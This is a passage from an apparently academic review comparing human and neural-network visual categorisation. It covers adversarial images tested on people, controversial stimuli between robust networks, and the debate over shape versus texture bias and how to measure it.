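Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second. They used three pairs of classes (cat and dog, spider and snake, broccoli and cabbage) and altered each photograph so that networks would label it as the other class in its pair. To find changes that might also fool people, they searched for ones that fooled ten convolutional networks at once. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the picture outside its centre, roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People could see changes of this size, but given enough time they still generally recognised the object.

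The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a burst of random high-contrast patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons. Any pattern laid over a photograph might make it harder to recognise, so in a control condition the researchers flipped the same change upside down before adding it. On two networks not used in the search, the upright changes succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

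People also made more mistakes with the upright changes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of people in each group. It estimates that the upright changes raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control.

In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the alteration only degraded the picture, they would choose "dog" half the time. Elsayed and colleagues found that people chose the targeted class significantly more often than that for all three pairs of classes, so the changes pushed them towards a particular answer.

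The upside-down control has a weakness, because an upright change may hide the parts of the animal that people need to identify it. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with unlimited viewing, people still made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accept that hidden detail may explain some of the effect they found with brief exposures.

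### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) first showed 200 people 48 fooling images, which were abstract patterns, and told them that a machine had labeled each one. For each image, people tried to pick the machine's label over one drawn at random from the other images. They succeeded 74% of the time, when chance was 50%. In later experiments, people chose from all 48 labels, or matched altered handwritten digits to the digits the machine had classified them as.

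For most of these experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which was 88% with 48 labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this share is a poor measure of how much people agreed. Someone who guesses at random 48 times among 48 labels will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one. Random guessers would get two or more about 26% of the time and exactly one about 37% of the time, so 45% of them would have counted as agreeing with the machine. The table gives the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the original data.

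| Task | Options | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static images | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered area | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
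| Altered three-dimensional objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement was above chance in every row but depended heavily on a few images. When people chose from 48 labels, they did no better than chance on 21 of the 48 patterns. One of the patterns they did well on, labelled "chainlink fence", looks like a chain-link fence.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and rough shape. For example, one pattern that the network labels "volcano" contains a fluorescent orange curve, so "volcano" is a sensible guess against random labels. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can have a glowing orange curve. Across ten such patterns, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with alternatives chosen this way, where chance is 25%. The network had all four labels available and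 was more than 99% confident in its choice.

The researchers also replaced each pattern with another that the same method produced for the same class. When they used the least recognisable versions, people chose the machine's label less often than chance. So a person may recognise one image that the network labels "penguin" but not another, which is hard to explain if people and the network share the category "penguin".

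### Tiny changes with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues also showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a certain class. Both copies stayed on the screen until people answered. In one of these experiments, with 389 people, neither copy showed that class. For example, both might show an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were sometimes asked to pick the more cat-like omelette and sometimes the more truck-like one. This is a good control because people who simply preferred the sharper copy would pick the same one whichever class they were asked about.

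The changes ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. Across these sizes, people picked the copy that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. At the smallest size, people picked it 52% of the time, while a network that had not helped to make the changes picked it 85.3% of the time. If a viewer detects the difference on some trials and guesses on the rest, a score of 52% means detecting it on 4% of trials, and 85.3% means detecting it on about 71%.

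When asked to classify a single altered picture, these people made few errors even at 16 steps. They knew they were looking at an omelette and leaned only very slightly towards the copy that a network would rate as more cat-like, so it would be misleading to say they were fooled. The participants who glimpsed a cat for 63 milliseconds and pressed "dog" came closer to being fooled, but only because they had so little time.

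Even a slight leaning suggests that human vision responds to some of the features that networks use and people supposedly do not. Convolutional networks and vision transformers both produced changes that influenced people. In a direct comparison, people found the transformer's changes, which tended to follow the edges of objects, more convincing. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. This supports the view that human categories are partly statistical too, but it doesn't explain why people give these regularities so little weight when deciding what a picture shows.

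### Performance and competence

People and networks may give different answers to the same picture because they have different categories, or the difference may come from the way the test works. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates these explanations using a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity because their hands are clumsy, but they show that they do know something about it by staring longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

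To compare people and machines fairly, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or fitting the task to each. The blurring layer in the brief-exposure experiment gave the network a human limit. This matters because a network receives the exact value of each pixel, while a person looks at a screen with imperfect eyes, and some adversarial changes are too small for the screen to display. Zhou and Firestone gave people a machine limit by having them choose from a list of labels, as a network must.

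The third recommendation comes from work on tiny crops of photographs. People recognise an object down to a certain crop size and then suddenly fail, whereas networks seemed to get worse gradually. But the experimenters had chosen the crops based on people's answers. When other researchers used crops chosen for a network, its accuracy dropped just as suddenly.

Firestone expects some differences between people and machines to survive a fair test. One candidate was the ability to judge whether two shapes are the same. People find this trivial, but nine convolutional networks did little better than chance after training. One proposed explanation was that these networks lack the brain's feedback connections. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later questioned this explanation in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, reporting that feedback might not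 be necessary for such visual reasoning tasks. Buckner warns of a related bias in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, that of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

The volcano experiment is a fair test by Firestone's standard, at least in its labels, since people and the network had the same four. The limited list therefore can't explain why the network was nearly certain about "volcano" when people could hardly choose between a volcano and a table lamp. Still, a softmax confidence of 99% isn't the same as a person's feeling of certainty, and the researchers chose the rival labels by their own judgement.

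### Using robust networks to change what people see

Most of the networks in these experiments had ordinary training. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its label when an image changes slightly, as people do, so it might also make the network's categories more like people's. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* by attacking networks trained this way and showing the altered images to people.

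The experiment used nine animal categories, such as dog, frog and crab, and four versions of a ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at different perturbation budgets. It used each network to guide a search for changes to photographs, with a Euclidean length of at most 30. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 color picture, alters each value by 30/√150,528, or about 8% of its range. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine categories.

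Changes found with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. At the largest size allowed, changes found with a robust network made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original category. When the search aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no effect. The disruption was similar for exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

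A likely reason is that a robust network ignores faint patterns, so an attack has to add something more substantial, such as a beak or an eye. The network and the people changed their answers along the same path through image space. That is relevant to comparing their boundaries even if, as one could object, the picture really does show a bird by then and nobody has been fooled. However, people changed their answers later on the path, needing about twice as large a change as a second network with the same kind of training.

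These experiments test which changes alter the answer. Model metamers test the opposite case, in which a network treats two very different images as the same. A researcher makes a metamer by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until a chosen layer of the network responds almost exactly as it does to another image, such as a photograph of a cat. If people see only noise in the result, the network has ignored differences that matter to them. Feather and colleagues reported in 2023 that people recognise metamers more easily when they come from adversarially trained networks.

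Metamers also differ from one network to another. Feather's group found that the metamers people could recognise were largely those that other networks could also recognise, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). Much of what a network wrongly ignores is therefore specific to that network.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

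A controversial stimulus is an image made so that two models confidently give it different labels. Researchers then show it to people to see which model they agree with. Golan and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When one network was robust and the other was not, people tended to agree with the robust one. When both were robust, the images were often unrecognisable. Confidently labelling such images counts against the networks, but it is little evidence of where they draw the boundary between two kinds of object, because nobody had trained them to reject images with no recognisable object.

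Reznik and colleagues avoided unrecognisable images by searching with BigGAN, a generative network trained on ImageNet. It turns 128 random numbers and a mixture of classes into a picture. The search adjusted only those numbers and two more that set the mixture, so every result contained something like an object. Suppose it assigns "lion" to network f and "race car" to network g. It then looks for the picture x with the lowest value of

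L = −ln f(lion | x) − ln g(race car | x),

where f(lion | x) is the probability that f gives to "lion". If each network gives its assigned class a probability of 0.9, L is 0.21. If f gives "lion" 0.99 but g gives "race car" only 0.01, L is 4.6. An evolutionary procedure tried 22 settings at a time and moved towards the better ones, for up to 500 rounds.

The researchers did this for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, which form six pairs. With eight classes, including a frog, a golden retriever and a container ship, there were 56 ways to assign a different class to each network in a pair. The researchers kept the three most controversial images for each combination, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images, choosing between the two labels with no time limit, so every image had ten answers.

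Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. A participant's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Much of the networks' low agreement with people follows from how the researchers chose the images.

On each image the two networks give opposite answers and people have to choose one of them, so every human answer matches exactly one network. If people agree with f 58% of the time, they agree with g 42% of the time. Average agreement across the four networks therefore has to be 50%, whatever people answer, and the four published figures average exactly 50%. The same constraint applies to the images on which people were unanimous, where Reznik and colleagues present near-chance agreement as further evidence.

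The individual scores could still have differed. In a simulation where one network's probabilities determined the human answers, that network scored 85% to 88%. If one network had scored 86%, the other three would have averaged 38%. So the result shows that none of the four stands out as having the human boundary. But four networks that were all close to the human boundary, each with a few errors of its own, could produce the same scores, because the search favors images that expose those errors. For the same reason, a score of 50% does not measure how common the errors are.

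Reznik and colleagues therefore also tested 17 other robust networks that had no part in making or choosing the images. This is a fairer test, because the way the images were chosen did not fix these networks' agreement with people in advance. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks' agreement with people exceeded chance by a little over half as much as people's agreement with each other did. The best of the 17 networks agreed with participants 73.2% of the time. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so there seems to be no single "robust network" boundary to compare with the human one.

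The comparison still favours people somewhat. All the images were selected because two robust ImageNet networks disagreed about them, and the 17 other networks were trained similarly and probably share some of the same weaknesses. Nobody searched for images that two people would disagree about. The gap of 14 percentage points may well be smaller on other generated images.

Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones did not agree more closely with people. But every network in the study had adversarial training, so the study can't show whether such training helps compared with none. Experiments by Golan's group and by Gaziv and colleagues did include ordinary networks, and they suggest that it does. Together, the results are consistent with adversarial training bringing a network's boundaries closer to people's but leaving a substantial gap. Most of the controversial images are probably too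 far from any training photograph for adversarial training to have affected their labels directly.

Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative training might do better because it may also constrain how a network labels images like these. In the 2020 experiments, generative and partly generative classifiers predicted people's answers better than purely discriminative ones. Those experiments used small images, and it is not yet known whether the same holds for ImageNet.

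### Colour borders and similarity judgements

A network can also learn boundaries close to human ones without being taught them. People divide the continuous rainbow into colours such as green and blue. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* tested whether a ResNet-18 trained only to name the objects in ImageNet images also divided the rainbow into categories.

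The researchers kept the trained network fixed and replaced its last layer with a new one, which they trained to sort coloured words into a few narrow bands of hue. They then tested it on every hue in between. If the network represented colour as a smooth scale, the border between two bands should shift whenever the bands shifted. They moved the bands many times and varied their number from four to nine, but the borders stayed largely in place and divided the hues into about seven regions.

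In a similar matching task with ten people, the network's borders between hues largely agreed with human ones. A network trained on the same photographs to distinguish natural from man-made scenes did not divide the hues as people do, so the colours in the photographs can't fully explain the result. Learning to recognise objects apparently encourages a network to treat certain hues as alike. This supports the view that a purely statistical learner can find some human boundaries, although the network learned from human names for objects and from pictures that people chose to take.

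A more direct approach is to train networks on human judgements of similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) trained one network to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures and used it to adjust others, which then matched human similarity judgements more closely. The experiment shows that networks can represent some of the structure of human categories when people supply it, but not that they would find it from photographs alone. Similarity judgements also don't determine exactly where one category ends and another begins. Two people can agree that a husky looks more like a wolf than a fox does, and still disagree about whether a blurred photograph shows a husky or a wolf.

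## Shape and texture as evidence for what an object is

A cue-conflict image shows an object with the shape of one class and the surface texture of another. Researchers can use these images to test the prediction that people classify objects by shape, while a network uses whichever cue was easier to learn.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

For years many researchers assumed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise edges first, then parts, then whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this against the opposite idea, that the networks mainly recognise surfaces. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday classes such as bear, bottle and car, and 48 pictures of textures, three per class. An animal's texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. Bottles and clocks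 have no distinctive surface, so their textures were pictures of many bottles or clocks side by side.

A technique called style transfer then combined an object with a texture. It adjusts the pixels of an image until a convolutional network responds to it in two required ways. The layout of the responses has to resemble the network's response to the object, while certain sums have to match those for the texture:

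Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p),

where Fᵢ(p) is the response of filter i at position p, and the sum runs over all positions. Gᵢⱼ is large if filters i and j tend to respond in the same places, wherever those places are. Shuffling the positions would not change it. The sums therefore record which small patterns a picture contains but not how they are arranged.

The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class, or 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 in all. They left 80 out of the analysis because both cues came from the same class. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. The shape bias is

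nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ),

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 labelled a cat with an elephant's skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its first three choices. Ten other people still showed a substantial shape bias when researchers asked them to ignore the shapes and name the textures. Shape also matters to young children when they learn what a word refers to.

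Networks may prefer texture partly because ImageNet doesn't require them to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that processes only 9 × 9 pixels at a time and cannot use the relations between distant patches. The right class was among its five highest-ranked classes for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. To make texture useless for classification, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. After training on the repainted pictures, the small-patch network got only 10.0% of new ones right by the same measure, while an ordinary ResNet-50 got 79.0%. The ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

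This network had the same architecture and labels as before, and it still didn't use objects as people do, such as by sitting on chairs. Changing the pictures was enough to make it rely on shape instead of texture, as one would expect if people and networks differ mainly in the data they learn from. However, the researchers chose to make texture uninformative because they already knew that people prefer shape. The experiment shows that a network can learn this preference from pictures alone, but not that it would learn it from ordinary pictures.

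### Parts without a whole

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, set shape against texture in a simpler way. They filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with the surfaces of other things, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, gave five of the images the shape's label and four the texture's label. By the formula above, that is a shape bias of 5/9, or 56%, but 31 of the 40 answers matched neither cue.

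Comparing the probabilities of the two labels gives a slightly different result. The texture label was more probable for 23 images and the shape label for 17. The shape label was more probable for 14 of the 20 artefacts but only three of the 20 animals. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, reports that networks classified such images by their texture, a stronger claim than these counts support. Geirhos and colleagues also found a weaker texture bias when they filled silhouettes in this way, so the size of the bias evidently depends on how the conflict between shape and texture is created.

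In other experiments, Baker and colleagues examined what kind of shape information the networks use. AlexNet and VGG-19 recognised some plain silhouettes but could not classify outline drawings or glass figurines. The researchers suspected that the networks were responding to short stretches of contour, such as the curve of an ear, rather than the overall form. To test this, they altered silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. When they rearranged the parts, human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When they kept the overall form and changed the contour's local details, people still recognised the objects easily, but the networks failed.

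The networks used shape, but only local shape. They classified an image as a bear if it contained bear-like contours, however they were arranged.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the cue-conflict test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Its textures contain colour and pieces of contour as well as surface patterns, because in style transfer a filter that responds to curved edges contributes to the sums Gᵢⱼ just as one that responds to fur does. The texture also covers the background, so it fills more of the image than the shape does. Finally, the people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

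A network that prefers texture in a conflict might not need it in an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 classes, mostly ones that a standard ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence. Each photograph had five versions:

- the original
- the picture cut into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffled, which breaks up the global shape
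- the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shape
- a smoothed picture that keeps the main edges but loses fine texture
- a greyscale picture.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds. They chose from a list of class names, without icons, or could answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on each altered version as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

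| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Vision transformer (DeiT) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

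The 6 × 6 shuffle preserves almost all the texture, since each tile is about 37 pixels wide, but the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. A network that recognised cats by their fur alone should have done much better. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

The evidence for local shape is good, but the evidence against texture is weaker. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing of about this strength removes only about half of a picture's texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle removes more than 80% of its shape, so the resulting losses in accuracy can't be compared directly. It is fairer to compare people with networks on the same pictures. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2.1% and the basic ResNet-50's by 20.5%, so the network relied much more on fine texture than people did.

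The tiles also have straight borders that no natural object has, and these could cause a network to make errors for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and add that modern training often blanks out squares of the picture, which may have prepared some networks for shuffled tiles.

CLIP came closest to people in the table, and the researchers suggest that this is because it learned from captions. But DeiT, which learned from ImageNet without captions, retained 73.0% of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 shuffle, compared with 75.8% for CLIP. CLIP also had far more training images. The two ResNet-50s are a better comparison because they have the same architecture, and the one trained with the newer procedure retained more than twice the share of its accuracy on the shuffle. The training data also matter, since Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s depended more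 on texture when trained on satellite images and more on colour when trained on medical images.

### Unclear pictures and misleading ratios

Another problem is that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise at all. Geirhos and colleagues mentioned this in a footnote, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured it. They asked 88 people to name the shapes in some images and the textures in others, and calculated how well the answers agreed using Fleiss' kappa:

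κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is how often two people give the same answer to the same image, and Pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. If people had 16 possible answers and used them equally often, two people would have agreed about three quarters of the time on a shape and about a third of the time on a texture.

Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, but people would be unlikely to agree so little if the textures were easy to recognise. The human shape bias may explain part of the low figure, since Geirhos and colleagues' participants also found it hard to ignore the shapes. Either way, a person who answers "cat" to a cat filled with an unrecognisable texture hasn't chosen shape over texture, because shape was the only cue they could use.

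The formula for shape bias can give a high score to a network that recognises hardly anything. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, even if it has not improved on shapes.

The result also depends on which labels the networks can choose from. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all their usual labels, the networks' first choice matched the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Limiting them to the benchmark's own classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%. For the same images, the shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all the labels and 40% with only the benchmark's classes.

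Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents one cue as purely as possible in each test image instead of putting shape and texture in conflict. Its 6,000 images come from 20 groups of ImageNet classes. Ten groups, such as clocks and hourglasses, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. People agreed much more about these images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

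Each image contributes 1/r to the score, where r is the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking. A network that ranks the correct label first, second and hundredth on three images scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. Kim and colleagues report both, along with each one's share of the total.

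On this measure, texture accounts for 0.49 of an ordinary ResNet-50's total, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Adversarial training strongly raised shape bias on the old test but made no significant difference on the new one. The old test also gave conflicting results on whether shape-biased networks are more accurate on ordinary photographs, depending on whether researchers varied the training or the architecture. On the new test, networks with a stronger shape preference were more accurate in both comparisons.

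The new figures, however, measure only how well a network recognises each cue by itself. A network that is equally good at both could still follow the texture whenever the two disagree. The researchers also chose classes that ImageNet networks could recognise from a single cue, so the 0.49 partly reflects how hard they made the clocks compared with the strawberries. They count the adversarial training result in their test's favour because they expected such training to have no effect. That expectation is open to doubt, because Gaziv and colleagues found changes with robust networks that were much more meaningful to people than those they found with an ordinary one.

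### What raises the shape bias

Larger networks with more varied training data have higher shape biases than the four in the original study. A large version of CLIP, trained on two billion captioned images, has a shape bias of 60%. Imagen, Google's text-to-image generator, reached 99% when other researchers used it as a classifier, slightly above the human score. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report both figures in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* and propose a simple explanation for Imagen's.

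Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels. Shrinking acts as a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps the coarse layout. Without changing CLIP, Wolff and colleagues shrank its test pictures in the same way and enlarged them again, or blurred them instead. CLIP's shape bias rose steadily as either treatment became stronger, and low-pass filtering alone could account for Imagen's high shape-bias score.

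CLIP's mistakes also became more like people's. Wolff and colleagues measured error consistency, which is 0 if two observers share errors only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they get exactly the same images wrong. CLIP's consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.35 when the images were shrunk and to 0.37 with the best amount of blur, compared with 0.31 for Imagen. Too much blur lowered it again. Blurring the test images helped more than training networks on blurred images, a method inspired partly by infants' poor eyesight.

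The likely reason is that people don't see all the detail either. The eye's optics blur an image slightly, and when an image is shown for only 200 milliseconds, the early stages of vision pass on less fine detail than they do with longer viewing. The blur that worked best for CLIP was close to the one that best approximates this loss of detail in human vision. In Firestone's terms, the blur gave the machine a human limit. Some of the difference in shape bias would then come from eyesight, not from categories.

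It can't be the whole difference, though, because people recognised nearly all of Geirhos and colleagues' texture pictures when shown them alone for the same length of time. They could name an elephant from a picture of its skin, but they still answered "cat" when that skin covered the shape of a cat.

Two networks can also have a high shape bias for different reasons. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted pictures coped better than an ordinary one with almost every kind of distortion, but did worse on blurred pictures. They suggest it had come to rely on sharp edges. Blurred CLIP gets its high score from coarse patterns, since blurring removes the sharp edges.

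Switching to a transformer seems to matter less than people once thought. In Burgert and colleagues' table, the plain vision transformer did about as well on shuffled tiles as the ResNet-50 with modern training. Kim and colleagues found that Swin and CMT, two later designs that combine local detail with a wider view, were more sensitive to shape than the plain transformer. They also found a preference for shape in DINOv2, a family of networks trained on images without labels or captions. So it seems a network can develop some preference for shape without a body or language.

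Language may still help in training image classifiers. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a frozen language model to guide this training. One of their methods makes the classifier produce similar visual features for classes with similar written descriptions. The clearest results concern misleading backgrounds. In one dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and an ordinary network recognised only 12.5% of those in front of land. The two forms of language guidance raised this to 18.2% and 20.2%, a small gain that still left about four out of five of these birds mislabelled.

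A stronger preference for shape can make a network worse at some tasks. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary network with one whose filters cover a wider area, a change that earlier work had linked to shape bias. They retrained only the last layer of each. The wider filters raised accuracy on silhouettes from 92.9% to 95.0% and on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6%, but lowered it on dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%. They don't report a cue-conflict score for either network, so the difference in shape bias is partly an assumption. But the drop for dogs makes sense, because many breeds have similar outlines and different coats. A shape bias also doesn't remove a network's other oddities, since Borji's reversed attack worked on a shape-biased transformer too.

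### Generative and discriminative training in one network

Imagen's score had encouraged the idea that generative training makes a network's vision more like people's. A classifier may need only the easiest texture to tell classes apart, while a generative network has to learn what whole pictures look like. But Imagen also shrinks its pictures, and it differs from ordinary classifiers in size, architecture and training data.

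Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, removed most of these differences by training one architecture in eleven ways. Their method uses something that ordinary training ignores. With scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for "cat", "dog" and "ship", the exponentials add up to about 11.2. Adding 1 to every score leaves the three softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the sum to about 30.5. The overall level of the scores is therefore free to carry other information, and the researchers used it to represent how probable the picture itself is:

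P(x) = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. The same scores then give both P(y|x), by the usual softmax, and P(x). Training maximises

(1 − α) log P(y|x) + α c log P(x),

averaged over the training images, where c keeps the two parts on a similar scale. At α = 0 this is ordinary classifier training, and at α = 1 it is purely generative.

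Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible image. The training procedure instead raises the sum of exponentials for real photographs and lowers it for images to which the network currently assigns high probability. Unlike an ordinary classifier, the network therefore has to give low probability to images that don't look like photographs, including those with convincing fur but no coherent animal.

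The researchers compared the eleven networks with people on six tests, and an intermediate value of α matched people best on every one. The best value was about 0.3 for which parts of a picture matter to recognition and 0.8 for how people's answers spread over ambiguous pictures. It was 0.5 to 0.6 for the other four tests, which covered the similarity of image patches, the glossiness of surfaces, errors on distorted pictures, and cue conflict.

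Some of these tests require naming objects, which the purely generative network (α = 1) cannot be expected to do because it was trained without labels. The comparison with the purely discriminative network (α = 0) is more informative, and it showed that adding a generative component helped. The gloss test is more informative still because it doesn't require naming an object. An earlier study had found that a generative network predicted people's judgements of gloss better than a discriminative one with a different architecture. When the architecture was held constant, the purely discriminative network did better than the purely generative one, and an equal mixture did best.

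Shape bias rose steadily with α rather than peaking at a middle value, and it reached nearly 70% in the best mixed networks. The researchers left the purely generative network out of their closer analysis because its labels are unreliable. For cue conflict, the "sweet spot" in their subtitle therefore probably reflects the need for enough discriminative training to label objects reliably.

Chang Ortega and colleagues cite the blurring result as showing that low-pass filtering reproduces part of the generative advantage, while Wolff and colleagues say the filtering explains most of it. Shrinking can't explain the new result, because the networks at every α received the same input. Generative training might still have an effect like blurring, by teaching a network to give less weight to fine detail. When the researchers altered cue-conflict images to make them more probable according to the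 more generative networks, the fine texture faded and the shape remained. But even the best mixed networks had lower error consistency with people than Imagen, so the balance of training is one of several influences.

### Texture or the arrangement of parts

Geirhos and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. An aeroplane filled with small clocks counts as an aeroplane with a clock "texture", but a network that labels it "clock" may be recognising the shapes of the clocks. An ear, a patch of stripes and a clock face all fit inside a small tile, and calling such patterns texture or local shape is partly a choice of words. The older convolutional networks all relied on small patterns. The claim that they relied on surface texture in particular has not held up well, and the same claim about networks in general is wrong for DINOv2 and the larger generative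 models.

Baker and colleagues' finding about the arrangement of parts is harder to dismiss. People evidently don't need the arrangement when they have other evidence, but they can use it when they have nothing else, which AlexNet and VGG-19 apparently could not do. People's accuracy fell to 28% on rearranged silhouettes, but they kept 96.5% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled photographs in large tiles. The two results are compatible because a shuffled photograph of a dog may still have the whole face in one tile, along with the fur and the colours, while a silhouette has only its outline.

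A high shape bias doesn't show that newer networks can use the overall arrangement of an object's parts. In the cue-conflict images, "shape" includes the contours inside an object as well as its outline, so a network that recognised a cat by the edges of one ear would score as well as one that used the whole animal's shape. Kim and colleagues found that networks' success with these shapes correlated with their success on edge drawings, but hardly at all with their success on silhouettes. Even Imagen's 99% shape bias could come from local contours. CLIP's good result on shuffled tiles shows that it can do without the overall arrangement, but not whether it can use it.

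The arrangement of an object's parts is also the aspect of shape that matters most to the argument from use. A chair with its legs on top of its seat has all the right parts and the right upholstery, but nobody can sit on it. If current networks still gave a silhouette the same label after its parts were rearranged, their labels would not depend on the property that determines what a person can do with the object. Testing this requires pictures that differ only in arrangement, as Baker and colleagues' silhouettes did.

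## Images unlike the training set

Distribution shift is a difference between the images in a system's training set and the images it has to label later. Researchers call the later images out-of-distribution. Experimenters can create them deliberately, such as a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which no photograph in ImageNet shows. They can also occur in ordinary use, when snow falls, a lens gets dirty or someone photographs a chair from above.

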